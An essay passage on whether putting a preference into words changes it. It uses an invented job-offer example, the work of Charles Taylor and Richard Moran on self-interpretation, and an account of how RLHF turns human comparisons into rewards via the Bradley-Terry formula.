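# Whether putting a preference into words changes it, and what that means for learning values from human feedback

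## How saying what you want could change what you want

People often find out what they want by trying to say it. Articulation is the act of putting a desire, feeling or value into words, for oneself or for others. It interests philosophers because the words may alter the desire they describe, or supply part of it. Psychologists and survey researchers face a related measurement problem, since the way they ask about a preference often affects what people report. More recently, the problem has arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems on human judgments about which of two outputs is better and treat those judgments as evidence of what people want.

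In an invented example, Marta has a steady job in the town where she grew up, and a company in another country offers her a better-paid one. A friend asks what she thinks of the offer. "I want security," she says. After they talk for a while, she says, "I am afraid to try anything else." Both are reasons to stay, but they are not equivalent. A ten-year contract from the foreign company would largely satisfy a desire for security but would do very little for a fear of trying anything else. Several things could have happened between her first answer and her second.

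### Five accounts

Perhaps Marta was afraid from the start, gave the fear a more respectable name, and later described it correctly. In that case, her desire stayed the same and her knowledge of it improved. Most people would probably think of this explanation first, and it is partly testable. If she was afraid all along, her past choices should show it, for instance her decision last year to turn down two safe jobs in other cities. Her feeling that she has finally found the right description is much weaker evidence, because a false description can produce that feeling too.

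It may also be that only Marta's answer changed. Suppose the friend began with "What matters to you in a job?" and later asked "So what's stopping you?" The first question was about something good and the second was about an obstacle, and Marta answered each accordingly. If the friend asked the first question again, she would talk about security again. This would be a response effect, in which the wording of a question changes a person's answer but not the desire. Wording is the most obvious cause, but the options offered, the format of the answer and the setting can have the same effect. Together with the question, they make up the elicitation, the procedure by which one person asks another for a preference.

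The second sentence may instead have caused a new desire. Marta hears herself say that she is afraid, dislikes the sound of it, and by the end of the week wants to stay less strongly than she did. Both sentences could have been true when she spoke them. This is causal influence, because speaking was one event and it brought about another, the weakening of her wish to stay.

On the constitutive account, the way a person understands a desire is part of what makes it that desire, so a new understanding changes the desire at once, rather than causing a change later. Wanting to stay home because it is safe and wanting to stay because one is hiding are different wants, even if both keep a person in the same house. Once Marta sees her wish as hiding, she already has a different wish. Carrigan (2022), in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life*, quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor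 as saying that formulating something inchoate "does not leave its object unchanged". Critics add that the words have no effect until the speaker believes them.

Finally, Marta may have had no settled preference to report. She had known about the offer for a day. She had a mortgage, a sister nearby and memories of a bad year abroad, but she had never weighed them together until her friend asked. Psychologists call a preference that a person forms while answering a constructed preference. If she had no view at all and answered only to be polite, they call her answer a non-attitude. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on teaching AI systems through guided reflection, describes preferences in new situations as "rarely pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted" and argues that reflection forms them out of latent values. If Marta had latent values, something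 about her was settled before she spoke, though not a preference between these two jobs.

More than one of these accounts can be true. Marta might correct a mistake about her fear and, an hour later, feel less desire to stay because of what she now knows. A transcript of the conversation would read the same under all five accounts, but someone who wanted to help her would need to know which applied. If she corrected a mistake, her friend should go by the second sentence. If only her answer changed, the friend has learned more about the questions than about Marta. If the friend's prodding caused a new desire, it is fair to ask whether the old one should still count.

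### Causes and parts

Causal and constitutive influence are easy to confuse because in both cases new words come with a new desire. A remark that makes someone blush is a simple example of a cause. The remark comes first, the blush follows after a measurable delay, and either can happen without the other. Some people wouldn't blush at the same remark, and a hot room can redden someone's face without one.

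A marriage that one partner sees as a failure is to that extent already failing, because part of what makes a marriage go well is that neither partner sees it that way. The view is partly constitutive of the failure, so it would be odd to ask how long it took to affect the marriage, or by what route. The view may also have ordinary causal effects. The partner may sulk and stop making plans, and six months later the marriage may be worse. But thinking a marriage is happy does not make it happy, so someone who believes in constitutive influence need not believe that people are always right about themselves.

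It is an open question whether Marta's wish to stay is more like the blush or the marriage, and it is hard to settle by experiment. A psychologist could ask a random half of a group to describe a wish, then compare what the two halves want. If they wanted different things, describing the wish made a difference, but both accounts predict that. A delay between the words and the change would point to a cause. Beyond that, the choice between the accounts rests mostly on arguments about what a desire is.

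The choice between these two accounts still matters to anyone who wants to measure desires. If the influence is causal, a gentler method might have measured the earlier desire before the question disturbed it. If the influence is constitutive, a method that didn't change Marta's understanding would have measured a different desire from the one she has after speaking, and neither measurement would be an undisturbed version of the other.

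### How comparisons become a reward

These distinctions matter in practice for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score, called the reward. Many games come with a score, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for good advice.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the score from people's choices instead. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip they preferred. Each clip lasted a second or two, and each pair took three to five seconds to judge. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which clip a person would prefer, while the robot or game player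 trained to score well on the model's predictions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which the team had no scoring rule.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3, a language model. Here the reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Annotators, whom developers pay or recruit to judge AI outputs, supply the comparisons.

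The step from choices to numbers uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to A, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of −1 predicts 27%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

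Training applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the network until the predicted choices fit the actual ones as closely as possible. In the simplest case, where many people compare the same two responses and a share *p* choose A, the inferred gap is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that Marta asks a chatbot about the job and the chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A tells her there is nothing wrong with wanting security. Reply B asks whether she is afraid. Developers show both to a thousand annotators and ask "Which reply is better?", and 730 choose A. The inferred gap is 1, and training will push the chatbot toward replies like A. Suppose the developers had instead asked "Which reply is worse?" and the annotators had split evenly. The two questions should reveal the same preference, since there are only two replies and no option to call them equal. Yet the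 change of wording would reduce the inferred gap to 0, and training would push the chatbot in neither direction. If half the annotators had seen each question, the pooled share would have been about 62% and the inferred gap about 0.47, which matches neither group.

The formula leaves room for error. In Lambert's description, each item has a latent strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With that allowance, a gap of 1 predicts 71% instead of 73%, and no gap, however large, predicts more than 95%. But random errors fall equally on both sides, so allowing for them doesn't correct for a question that tilts everyone the same way. Collecting more data doesn't either. A thousand comparisons fix the share to within about three percentage points, so the developers in the example would get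 a fairly precise estimate of either 1 or 0 for the gap, depending on which question they used.

### What the method takes for granted

Treating a reward gap as a fact about what people want therefore requires assuming that the annotator had a preference before the question came, and that it is the same preference however someone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out nearly the same two assumptions, that each person has a preference about the response and that the task validly captures it. They add a third, that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Critics of RLHF have mostly challenged the third. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first two come first logically, and they seem right, because there is little point in arguing over how to combine preferences if some of the answers are not preferences.

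Others have raised the same worry. In *The Nature of Preferences*, another chapter of the same textbook, Lambert notes that RLHF assumes human preferences exist in some form, which some behavioral economists have denied. Lambert adds that preferences may shift while an annotator works through a long series of examples, although the mathematics treats each judgment as independent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most methods for aligning AI with human values assume that the preferences they elicit do not change over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that much of the field still aims to match preferences "as they are", even though AI systems help shape them.

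One reasonable defense of the method is that it works without these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues say the reward estimate predicts preferences if one views it as a hidden factor behind the person's judgments. An engineer can instead treat the reward model as a way to forecast which button people will press. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this defense. They write that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different defense, which is that annotators mostly don't report what they want for themselves. They judge whether a response is good of its kind, such as whether it follows the instruction, and that sort of question may have a fairly stable answer.

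These defenses work well for backflips. The contractors knew what a backflip was, and hardly anyone's view of one depends on how the question is asked. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that preferences are probably stable where one response is clearly better than the other. The defenses work much less well for the two replies to Marta. Annotators there have to decide what counts as good advice for a stranger who may be frightened, and many of them will be thinking about it for the first time. A forecast of button presses also becomes less reliable the more the conditions in which people pressed the buttons differ from those in which the chatbot will talk to Marta.

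In the 2017 method, contractors could mark two clips as equally good, and the pair went into the data as an even split. If they said they could not compare the clips, the pair was left out. This is sensible for videos of robots, but on harder questions it would exclude the people who had no preference and were willing to admit it.

### Four questions

*Did more than the answer change?* If Marta's second sentence was a response effect, she should make the same choice about the job, and answer related questions the same way, as she would have after the first sentence. Ghafouri and colleagues list two signs of a genuine preference: it predicts what the person chooses, and it is consistent with the person's other attitudes. A study that collects only one more answer usually cannot rule out a response effect.

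*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked briefly with a language model about a decision that pulled their values in different directions. The model's instructions named no values and barred it from advocating any, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. People's priorities still shifted for a time toward personal interests and away from their relations with others. A person's ranking of values normally changes over years, so a shift after one conversation is striking even if it fades. But duration alone doesn't show whether people's desires changed or only their answers. A desire can really change for just an afternoon, and a new answer can persist merely because the person remembers giving it and wants to seem consistent.

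Asking whether the person accepted the description does the most to separate causal from constitutive influence. Suppose the friend had said "You're just scared" and Marta had thought it was nonsense. The remark might still sting, and she might take the job to prove the friend wrong. That would be causal influence without acceptance. Constitutive influence requires her to take the description as true of herself, because her own understanding of the wish is supposed to make the difference. An annotator who ticks a box next to somebody else's phrase may have only weakly accepted it as a description of their own preference.

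What an AI system should aim at depends on whether the person already had a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who are learning what they already wanted from people whose values change. In the first case, the system can aim at a true underlying preference even before the person has worked it out. In the second, the later preference need not be better informed than the earlier one, and it is unclear which the system should serve. If Marta had no preference before the conversation, there was no earlier one to aim at.

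This is also the hardest of the four to answer, because the obvious way to find out is to ask beforehand, and asking is another elicitation. If Marta's friend had asked a few hours earlier, that conversation might have formed her preference. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing people they asked with similar people they did not ask, or by looking at choices people made before anyone questioned them. The two jobs Marta turned down last year would be evidence of the second kind, but even that evidence would have more than one possible explanation, since she may have wanted to stay near her sister.

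## Redescribing a feeling of guilt

Suppose Marta wants to stay partly out of guilt. Her father had a minor stroke during her bad year abroad, and she has felt guilty ever since about not flying home for three weeks. While talking about the job offer, she remembers that her sister phoned at the time to say their father was fine and Marta should stay where she was. She comes to think she did nothing wrong. The guilt fades, and she feels relief, along with some embarrassment at having blamed herself for so long.

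Charles Taylor thinks such changes happen because the interpretations people accept of emotions like guilt and love partly constitute those emotions. In "The Concept of a Person" (1981), he writes that when he comes to see his guilt as false, or his love as self-deluded, "the emotions themselves are different". On this view, a feeling of guilt is not a "fully independent object" that stays the same whatever the person thinks of it and that she could check a description against.

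Taylor (1977), in *What Is Human Agency?*, had already made a similar claim about desires. Carrigan (2024) quotes the main passage in *Articulating what is latent is easier then articulating what is repressed*. Taylor argues that articulating a desire changes it, whereas calling a table brown or a line of mountains jagged is a simple description because it doesn't change the thing described.

However, Taylor's test for independence covers two different kinds of change. He says that describing a fully independent object changes neither what the object is nor how evident it is to us. But a thing can become more evident without changing, as a table does under a flashlight. If talking just made Marta's guilt plainer to her, the guilt would fail Taylor's test, even though she would only have learned something about herself. Taylor also says that an articulation shapes "our sense of what we desire",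 which is weaker than saying that it shapes the desire itself, so the stronger claim has to rest on the guilt example.

### Desires that people judge

*What Is Human Agency?* starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is first-order, and the wish not to want cigarettes is second-order. Frankfurt thought that second-order desires help to set people apart from other animals. Taylor agrees that evaluating desires is distinctively human, but he thinks people do it in two ways, only one of which has much to do with who they are.

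If Marta is choosing between the beach and the mountains for a holiday, she only has to ask which she wants more. She has nothing against the desire she doesn't act on. Taylor calls someone who evaluates desires in this way a simple weigher. Strong evaluation is his term for judging desires by their worth, in words such as "noble" and "base" or "courageous" and "cowardly". If Marta decides against staying in town because it would be cowardly, she rejects the wish to stay because of the kind of wish it is, however strong it is. Taylor adds that she takes the standard to hold independently of her preferences.

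Taylor's idea of strong evaluation connects the claim about feelings to the claim about desires. Guilt includes the judgment that one has done wrong, so it makes sense that rejecting the judgment should affect the guilt. Seeing a wish as cowardly or generous also involves a judgment, about whether the wish deserves any weight. When Marta stops calling her wish "security" and accepts the word "hiding", she also changes that judgment. In AI research, some interviews meant to record people's values draw on Taylor's idea.

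But Marta could condemn her wish to stay and still want to stay as much as she did before. Strong evaluation shows that descriptions of desires are often far from neutral, but it doesn't yet show that a new description makes a new desire.

Taylor limits the claim. In "Self-Interpreting Animals", also from 1977, he denies that people can change their emotions arbitrarily by giving them different names. He also insists that an articulation can be wrong, as the words "false" and "self-deluded" imply. In his later book *Sources of the Self*, quoted at length in Scripter's *Moral Articulacy* (2013), he likewise favors the terms that make the best sense of our lives after "correction of the errors we detect". But if Marta's understanding of her guilt makes it what it is, it is hard to see how she could have misunderstood it.

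### Having the concepts and applying them

Richard Moran (2001) argues in *Authority and Estrangement* that the puzzle arises because people have used "self-constitution" to mean several different claims. Some are true and fairly harmless, and others are much more doubtful.

The emotions a person can have depend partly on the concepts they have. Someone whose only concepts for emotions are feeling good and feeling not so good will have a narrower range of emotions than someone with the vocabulary of Henry James, and not just fewer names for them. A person who recognizes no difference between shame and embarrassment is unlikely to feel either. Illness is different, since a person who can't tell a heart murmur from heartburn can still have one without the other. Moran explains the contrast by pointing out that envy and gratitude are ways of understanding a situation, and nobody can understand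 a situation in a way for which they lack the concepts. An ulcer isn't a way of understanding anything, even when resentment caused it, so a person can have one without having the concept of an ulcer.

The linguist John McWhorter, writing about Taylor's work on language, finds a version of this claim relatively uncontroversial. He thinks that animals without language plainly feel joy, sadness and anger, but that pride and remorse depend on a code of ethics, which a community needs language to maintain.

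Marta needs some concept of wrongdoing to feel guilty at all, but we can't infer from this what happens when she applies the concept of guilt to herself on a particular occasion. As Moran says, a sophisticated emotional vocabulary can coexist with chronic illusions about one's own feelings, and may even contribute to them. Evidence that a richer vocabulary makes for a richer emotional life would therefore not support Taylor's claim about redescribing guilt.

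People can presumably be envious without realizing it, so it is hard to believe the bolder claim that they must apply the concept of an emotion to themselves before they can have it. Moran does accept a weaker version. To be envious, a person must have certain thoughts about herself and her situation, perhaps that a colleague has something she wants and lacks, but she need not think "I am envious". This is compatible with the independence of Marta's guilt. To feel guilty, she has to think that she let her father down, but she can think that without ever noticing that she feels guilty.

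These are all claims about what an emotion requires, but Taylor needs a claim about what is enough to change one. He says that adopting a new interpretation is enough to change the emotion. This could mean that the emotion becomes what the person now takes it to be, or only that it changes in some respect, perhaps not the one the person has in mind.

### Torn or wholehearted

Some interpretations do become true because a person believes them, as is partly the case when someone sees her marriage as a failure. Moran finds the same pattern in ambivalence. He defines a person as wholehearted about something if she has no contrary thoughts about it, conscious or not, and as ambivalent if she has any.

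If Marta thinks "I'm in two minds about staying", that thought is itself a kind of doubt, so having it makes her ambivalent. If she thinks "I am completely committed to staying", the thought can't make her wholehearted, because it doesn't remove the doubts she already had, including any she hasn't noticed. This asymmetry is a matter of logic, since one doubt is enough to make her ambivalent and being wholehearted requires having none. Similarly, people can undermine their trust in someone by doubting it but can't create trust by announcing it.

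Ambivalence comes in degrees, and thinking oneself ambivalent guarantees only the smallest degree, which Moran says may be no deeper than a passing thought. He adds that the asymmetry would disappear if both conditions were matters of degree, or if both were absolute. When Marta says she is torn, she must be right, but her friend learns almost nothing about how torn she is.

Even the small guarantee may not hold. Suppose a therapist persuades Marta that she is ambivalent about staying, although she feels no pull toward leaving. She now doubts that she is wholehearted, but it is less clear that she has any doubt about staying, as ambivalence would seem to require. Moran could reply that being prone to doubt her wholeheartedness is already a slight departure from it, but then the word "wholehearted" would apply to very little.

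Guilt is more than the absence of innocence, and thinking "I feel guilty" isn't enough to make someone feel guilty. Moran concludes that describing a mental state can make the description true, but only in a special range of cases that excludes most of mental life.

### Pride without sin

That leaves the more modest idea that a new interpretation changes the emotion without necessarily becoming true of it. Moran imagines two people who are grateful to a benefactor. The first sees his gratitude as simple, and the second sees his own, and perhaps everyone's, as mixed with resentment. They will probably feel and act differently toward the benefactor. The second person may still be wrong about himself, because he may feel no resentment. But a description of his gratitude that left out his cynical view of it would be seriously misleading.

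Pride is the more striking example. A man may see his own pride as sinful. If there is no such thing as sin, his thinking so can't make it sinful. But his pride still differs from that of a man who has never worried about it, and from his own before he began to worry. Moran's reason is that the man's view of his pride is also a view of the things he is proud of. To see the pride as sinful is to see his wealth or beauty as unworthy, and its appeal as a temptation. If he became entirely convinced of this, it would eventually make no sense to call what he feels pride, since a proud person has to see something valuable in what he is proud of.

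This goes a long way toward solving the puzzle about error. A false view of a feeling can change the feeling and remain false.

One might object that the solution is trivial. If "Marta's guilt" means her whole outlook on her father's illness, including what she thinks about her guilt, then any new thought about the guilt changes it, in the way that adding a sentence changes a book. Moran agrees that the point is purely logical. He defends it by saying that when people ask whether someone is grateful, they want to know that person's attitude toward the benefactor, not about some separate item called gratitude. That seems right about gratitude. But on this reading the constitutive claim would hold for every new thought about a feeling, however idle, and it wouldn't help anyone tell which redescriptions affect what a person does later. The pride example is more substantial because the man has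 changed his mind about his wealth as well as his pride.

### Belief does the work

Taylor seems to be making more than a logical claim. He writes that understanding "helps shape the emotion" and that a new formulation "can frequently change how we feel". Moran argues that the word "frequently" shows the connection can't be logical, since logical connections always hold. He thinks that by conflating causal and logical claims, Taylor and others have made self-description look like word magic, as if naming a feeling could transform it.

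He traces part of the trouble to their choice of verbs. They say that people interpret, articulate, describe or see their emotions in new ways, but hardly ever that people believe something new about them. People can describe a thing however they like. For an exercise, an art student can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, and even learn from doing so, without changing her mind about who painted it. But she can't believe it is a Rembrandt just because the exercise calls for it, since people can believe something only for reasons to think it true.

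The same is true of feelings. If Marta describes her guilt in a way she doesn't believe, the description won't change the guilt. A description she does believe may change it, but she can't choose that description at will. Taylor was right that renaming an emotion doesn't alter it, and Moran's point about belief explains why.

Marta felt guilty because she believed she had let her father down, so her guilt lost its basis when she stopped believing it. Similarly, fear often gives way to relief when someone learns that there was no danger. Beliefs affect pain much less, because pain isn't an attitude toward anything. Emotions don't always follow beliefs, however. People with phobias may know that their fear is baseless and still be afraid.

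Moran concludes, against Taylor, that Marta's new understanding doesn't alter what she felt last year. She felt guilt then, and a different feeling has since replaced it. The old guilt was independent in the ordinary sense even though it didn't last, because whether almost anything lasts depends on what else happens. If this is right, Taylor's main example is a case of causal influence. Unlike the remark that makes someone blush, Marta's change of belief gives her a reason to stop feeling guilty, but it still causes the change in feeling.

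In *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, Blattberg similarly complains that Taylor blurs the difference between creating something and interpreting it. Taylor has said that interpretation can involve inventing meaning as well as discovering it, and Blattberg replies that making a work of art is a different activity from making sense of one. The complaint fits the guilt example well, because Marta has to find out whether she did anything wrong, while a novelist can decide that a character did not.

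### Thirst, ambition and being a good parent

An argument about emotions does not obviously apply to desires, and it probably applies to some much better than to others. Later in the book, Moran separates brute desires from judgment-sensitive ones. Brute desires, such as those that come with hunger or exhaustion, simply come over a person. Judgment-sensitive desires depend on beliefs about what makes their objects worth wanting. His example is the wish to change jobs. If the new job turns out to involve heavier lifting in a more toxic workplace, the person loses the justification for wanting it and normally stops wanting it. A judgment-sensitive desire only has to be of a kind that deliberation could produce, even if it arose some other way. Moran thinks most of the desires people act on are judgment-sensitive.

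Thirst is a brute desire. Suppose a patient learns that a drug is making her thirsty and that her body has plenty of water. She now regards the thirst as a nuisance and may decide not to drink, but she is as thirsty as before. Her total state has changed in the purely logical sense, because she has a new opinion about her thirst, but not in any sense that would matter to a nurse asking how thirsty she is.

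Ambition is more complicated. A doctor wants to run her department and thinks her motive is to improve it. After an argument with her husband, she comes to see the wish as vanity. This resembles the pride example, because seeing the ambition as vain partly means thinking less of the position. She may then stop wanting the position, as Marta stopped feeling guilty. Or she may still want it despite her contempt for the ambition, as someone with a phobia stays afraid despite knowing there is nothing to fear. Moran regards this second outcome as an impairment, because what the person thinks desirable no longer affects what she desires.

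The doctor may also be wrong about her ambition. If she would want the job just as much with no title and no one outside the hospital knowing, then vanity is at most a small part of it, whatever she believes after a bad evening. Her ambition already had a character before she described it, so although a desire can respond to a person's judgment, that judgment can still be wrong.

The wish to be a good parent is the most favorable case for Taylor, because an evaluation is part of what the person wants. Nobody can have this wish without some idea of what a good parent is, and that idea can change. Suppose a father thinks a good parent protects a child from failure, but after many conversations with his wife, he comes to think a good parent lets a child fail now and then. A year in which his son failed at nothing, which would once have pleased him, would now worry him. If a desire is partly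 defined by what would satisfy it, he has a new desire. The desire changes as soon as his understanding does, because the understanding is part of what he wants.

But perhaps the father always wanted to be a good parent, whatever that involves, and has now learned more about what it involves. Similarly, someone who wants to catch the fastest train doesn't acquire a new basic desire when they learn that it is the 9:15 and not the 9:40. The father would probably favor this account himself, because he thinks he used to be wrong, and a mere change in what he wants wouldn't imply that he was.

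The two accounts may fit everything he does from now on equally well, so his past is a better way to distinguish them. If he always wanted to be a good parent, whatever that took, then evidence that his protectiveness was harming his son should have troubled him even before the conversations. A father who only wanted his son never to fail would have had less reason to care. Real parents are probably somewhere in between, and it may often be impossible to tell which kind of father someone was.

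*Beyond Words*, a philosophy paper about commitments that people can't explain, suggests another difficulty for Taylor. It argues that people commonly have completely sufficient reasons for a commitment without being able to say what they are. A mother may have good reasons for letting her daughter climb trees years before she can state any of them. When she finally finds the words, they describe an understanding that was already guiding her. Understanding may therefore be part of what makes a desire the desire it is without having to be put into words.

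### Taylor's best reply

Taylor can agree, with little revision to his view, that a description has to be believed before it changes anything. The passage that Moran criticizes already refers to "the interpretations we accept", and accepting an interpretation of oneself is very close to believing it. To that extent, Moran's criticism applies to how Taylor presents his view.

Taylor's larger purpose doesn't require that renaming a feeling can change it, either. Scripter explains that Taylor is arguing against the view that the natural sciences could explain human beings completely without mentioning how people understand themselves. He says that a human being is "always partly constituted by self-interpretation". Moran's pride example is enough to support much of this, because nobody could describe that man accurately without mentioning that he thinks his pride is sinful. Whether the natural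 sciences have to leave such facts out is a separate question. Richard Rorty complained that Taylor ignored the possibility of a naturalism that doesn't try to reduce them to anything else.

The more interesting part of the reply concerns feelings that are not yet definite. Moran's account works well when a person gives up a clear belief, as Marta did when she stopped believing "I let my father down". But the heaviness she felt when the job offer arrived was not clearly fear, loyalty to her family or tiredness, and she had no belief about it to give up. Putting the feeling into words gave her something to believe. Before that, it may not have been definitely fear or definitely loyalty. If so, putting it into words did not replace one definite feeling with another.

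This also lets Taylor explain how an articulation can be wrong about a feeling it helps to form. An unsettled feeling can rule out some descriptions and still fit more than one. "I'm bored by the whole idea" would have been false of Marta. "I'm afraid" and "I can't leave my family" might both have been faithful to what she felt, and the feeling would have settled toward whichever she came to accept. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor's later book *The Language Animal* distinguishes "accessive" disclosure, which is descriptive, from "existential" disclosure. This distinction suits his reply because it means Marta's sentence could do more than describe a feeling that was already complete.

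The idea that feelings can be unfinished in this way has some clinical support. In *Unformulated Experience*, the psychoanalyst Donnel Stern (1983) reports that when patients become able to think about a part of life they had not accepted, "seldom are fully formulated thoughts simply waiting to be discovered". Patients are usually confused at first, and the thoughts that emerge are murky.

Other reports suggest the opposite. Carrigan quotes the analyst Bruce Fink, who describes patients who dimly sense that they had always known what they have just managed to say. Freud heard the same from his patients. Neither kind of report is strong evidence. People might be confused because they are reluctant to admit a definite thought, and finding a good phrase for something might create the illusion of having always known it. Carrigan suggests that Taylor's work applies better to what is latent in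 people than to what they have repressed, which seems a fair limit on the reply.

Moran could accept much of this. He allows that "I don't know what I want" sometimes expresses an indefiniteness in the desires themselves, which a person ends by forming a desire rather than discovering one. He and Taylor would then disagree mostly about how many feelings and desires are unsettled in this way. Guilt about a particular act is seldom unsettled, because the person already has a fairly clear idea of what she did and why it was wrong. Taylor's example therefore suits his opponent, and Marta's feeling about a job she heard of yesterday would have supported Taylor's view better.

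## "I don't know what I want"

The evening after their conversation, Marta tells her friend, "I don't know what I want." The friend could hear this as a request for help finding out what she wants. Marta has turned down two jobs in other cities and changes the subject whenever anyone mentions moving, so perhaps she has a settled wish to stay and hasn't recognized it. But she might mean that she has thought about the money, the mortgage and her sister and still hasn't decided. In that case there is no hidden wish to find, and she will have to make up her mind because more facts about her past won't end her uncertainty.

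Moran calls a question about oneself theoretical if the answer is a discovery, and deliberative if the answer is a decision or commitment. He finds the same ambiguity in talk about feelings. "I don't know how I feel about that" often means "I don't know what to feel about it", said by someone still sorting out a mixed reaction. "What is this that I feel?" is usually a theoretical question. A man might ask it if he thought he had no particular feelings for a certain woman, but is self-conscious around her and feels what could only be jealousy when he sees her with other people. He is working out his feelings from the signs, much as a friend might.

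The theoretical question rarely comes up with intentions. Someone who asks "What am I going to wear?" is normally deciding what to wear, not trying to learn about an intention she formed earlier. Once she settles on the blue coat, she knows what she will wear and can tell other people. She knows it because she has reasons to wear the coat, so it would be odd to ask for her evidence.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, on whom Moran draws, gave a similar account of desires. A person who doesn't know what he wants to do considers the options and reaches a decision, "from which a definite desire emerges". He now knows what he wants because he has just formed the desire, not because he has found a better description of one he already had. Hampshire meant this to apply to desires that depend on thought, so it doesn't cover hunger.

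In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) describes wondering how to handle a situation with a friend and concluding that, on balance, he doesn't want to tell the friend what a reader said about his manuscript. "The conclusion I reach is my desire," he writes, and he doesn't then have to bring the desire about. Because the conclusion is about what he wants on balance, reaching it needn't remove competing desires. Marta could conclude that on balance she wants to go and still feel a strong pull toward staying.

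The two questions can also arise together. Marta might discover that for years she has most wanted to live near her sister. That would answer the theoretical question, but she could still ask whether to keep putting that wish first.

### Thinking about the job

When people deliberate about what they want, they mostly don't think about themselves. The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed this about beliefs. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Moran and others call this transparency. In the same way, Marta answers "Do I want this job?" by thinking about the job, including the work, the pay and how far it is from her sister.

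Whether a job is worth having and whether Marta wants it are separate facts, so it isn't obvious why thinking about the job should tell her anything about herself. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains that the shortcut works only to the extent that a person's reasons determine her attitudes. If Marta's view of the job decides whether she wants it, she settles what she wants by working out that view, and she needs no evidence about herself. If her view makes no difference to what she wants, the shortcut will mislead her. Moran therefore regards transparency as an achievement that logic alone doesn't guarantee.

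He calls a statement made in this way, as a commitment, an "avowal", and one based on evidence about oneself an "attribution". "I want to stay", said as the conclusion of thinking about the two jobs, is an avowal. "Judging by my record, I want to stay" is an attribution.

The difference between attributing a feeling to yourself and avowing it is clearest when someone can do only one. Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from her analyst's interpretations and her own sense of the evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she thinks about that person, she can't say that he did betray her. She can attribute the feeling to herself but can't avow it. Moran then supposes that she can read her own mind telepathically, so that she always knows what she feels without inference or error. Even then she couldn't avow the feeling, because her opinion of what the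 man did would have no bearing on it.

Wittgenstein remarked that people say "I hope you'll come" but not "I believe I hope you'll come". The guest wants the speaker to express a hope, and the second sentence only reports one. Sounding more certain wouldn't help, because "I'm quite certain I hope you'll come" is no warmer as an invitation.

For Moran, avowal and attribution are two ways of knowing about the same desire, so they can conflict. Suppose Marta avows that she wants to go, then misses three visa appointments. She didn't base her avowal on evidence about her conduct, but the missed appointments still count against it.

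In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Brie Gertler defends the empiricist view that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification, against the objection that this view makes people mere observers of their own thoughts. That dispute is about how Marta knows what she wants. Even if she knew it from evidence, she could have formed the desire a minute earlier by making a decision.

### What a friend can settle

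The friend might say, "You want to stay. You always have," and be right about the past. If Marta was asking the theoretical question, this may answer it. The friend has known her for years, has no stake in the result, and may judge her habits better than she does.

If Marta was deliberating, the friend's remark can still help her. A wish that has lasted ten years probably won't disappear when she gets on the plane, and she would be worse off living with it unsatisfied, so the fact that she has it is a reason to weigh in her decision. The friend can also correct a mistake, such as by pointing out that the contract allows her to work from home every third month. The friend might even correctly predict that she will decide to stay.

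Marta can believe everything her friend has said about her and still ask whether staying is worth wanting. Even if she replies, "You know me best, so I'll stay," she has concluded for herself that her friend's judgment is a good enough reason.

Moran shows why with an example. Someone who can't decide whether to take a job resolves to take it if a coin lands heads. It does, and the person thinks, "I'll flip it again to make sure." But a second toss can't make anything surer, because the first already settles the question if the person is willing to abide by it. If the person isn't, that is good evidence that the next result won't be binding either.

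The first toss may still teach the person something. Seeing heads may make them vividly imagine life in the new job for a moment and feel dismay. This can be a real discovery, but it comes from imagining the job, and they can already consider the reasons against the job without tossing again.

The fact that nobody else can draw Marta's conclusion matters for measurement, though it may sound trivial. If her desire is still unformed on Tuesday, no method could have found it that day, however accurate or gentle. A good enough method could at most have found the considerations influencing her and predicted what she would come to want.

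### Living up to the answer

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority over their desires because they help to make them, and that a privileged view of one's own mind would not give anyone that authority. But in McGeer's view, reaching a conclusion about what to want can leave a desire largely unformed, because a full desire is a complex disposition to think, speak, feel and act in certain ways. For example, Marta can conclude on Tuesday that she wants to go, yet find herself reading the local job advertisements by Thursday.

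McGeer compares this to learning to fly. A new pilot knows that in some conditions her bodily sense of the plane's position is misleading and that she should follow the instruments. She also knows that under stress she may trust that sense anyway, so it makes sense for her to have a warning buzzer and an attentive copilot.

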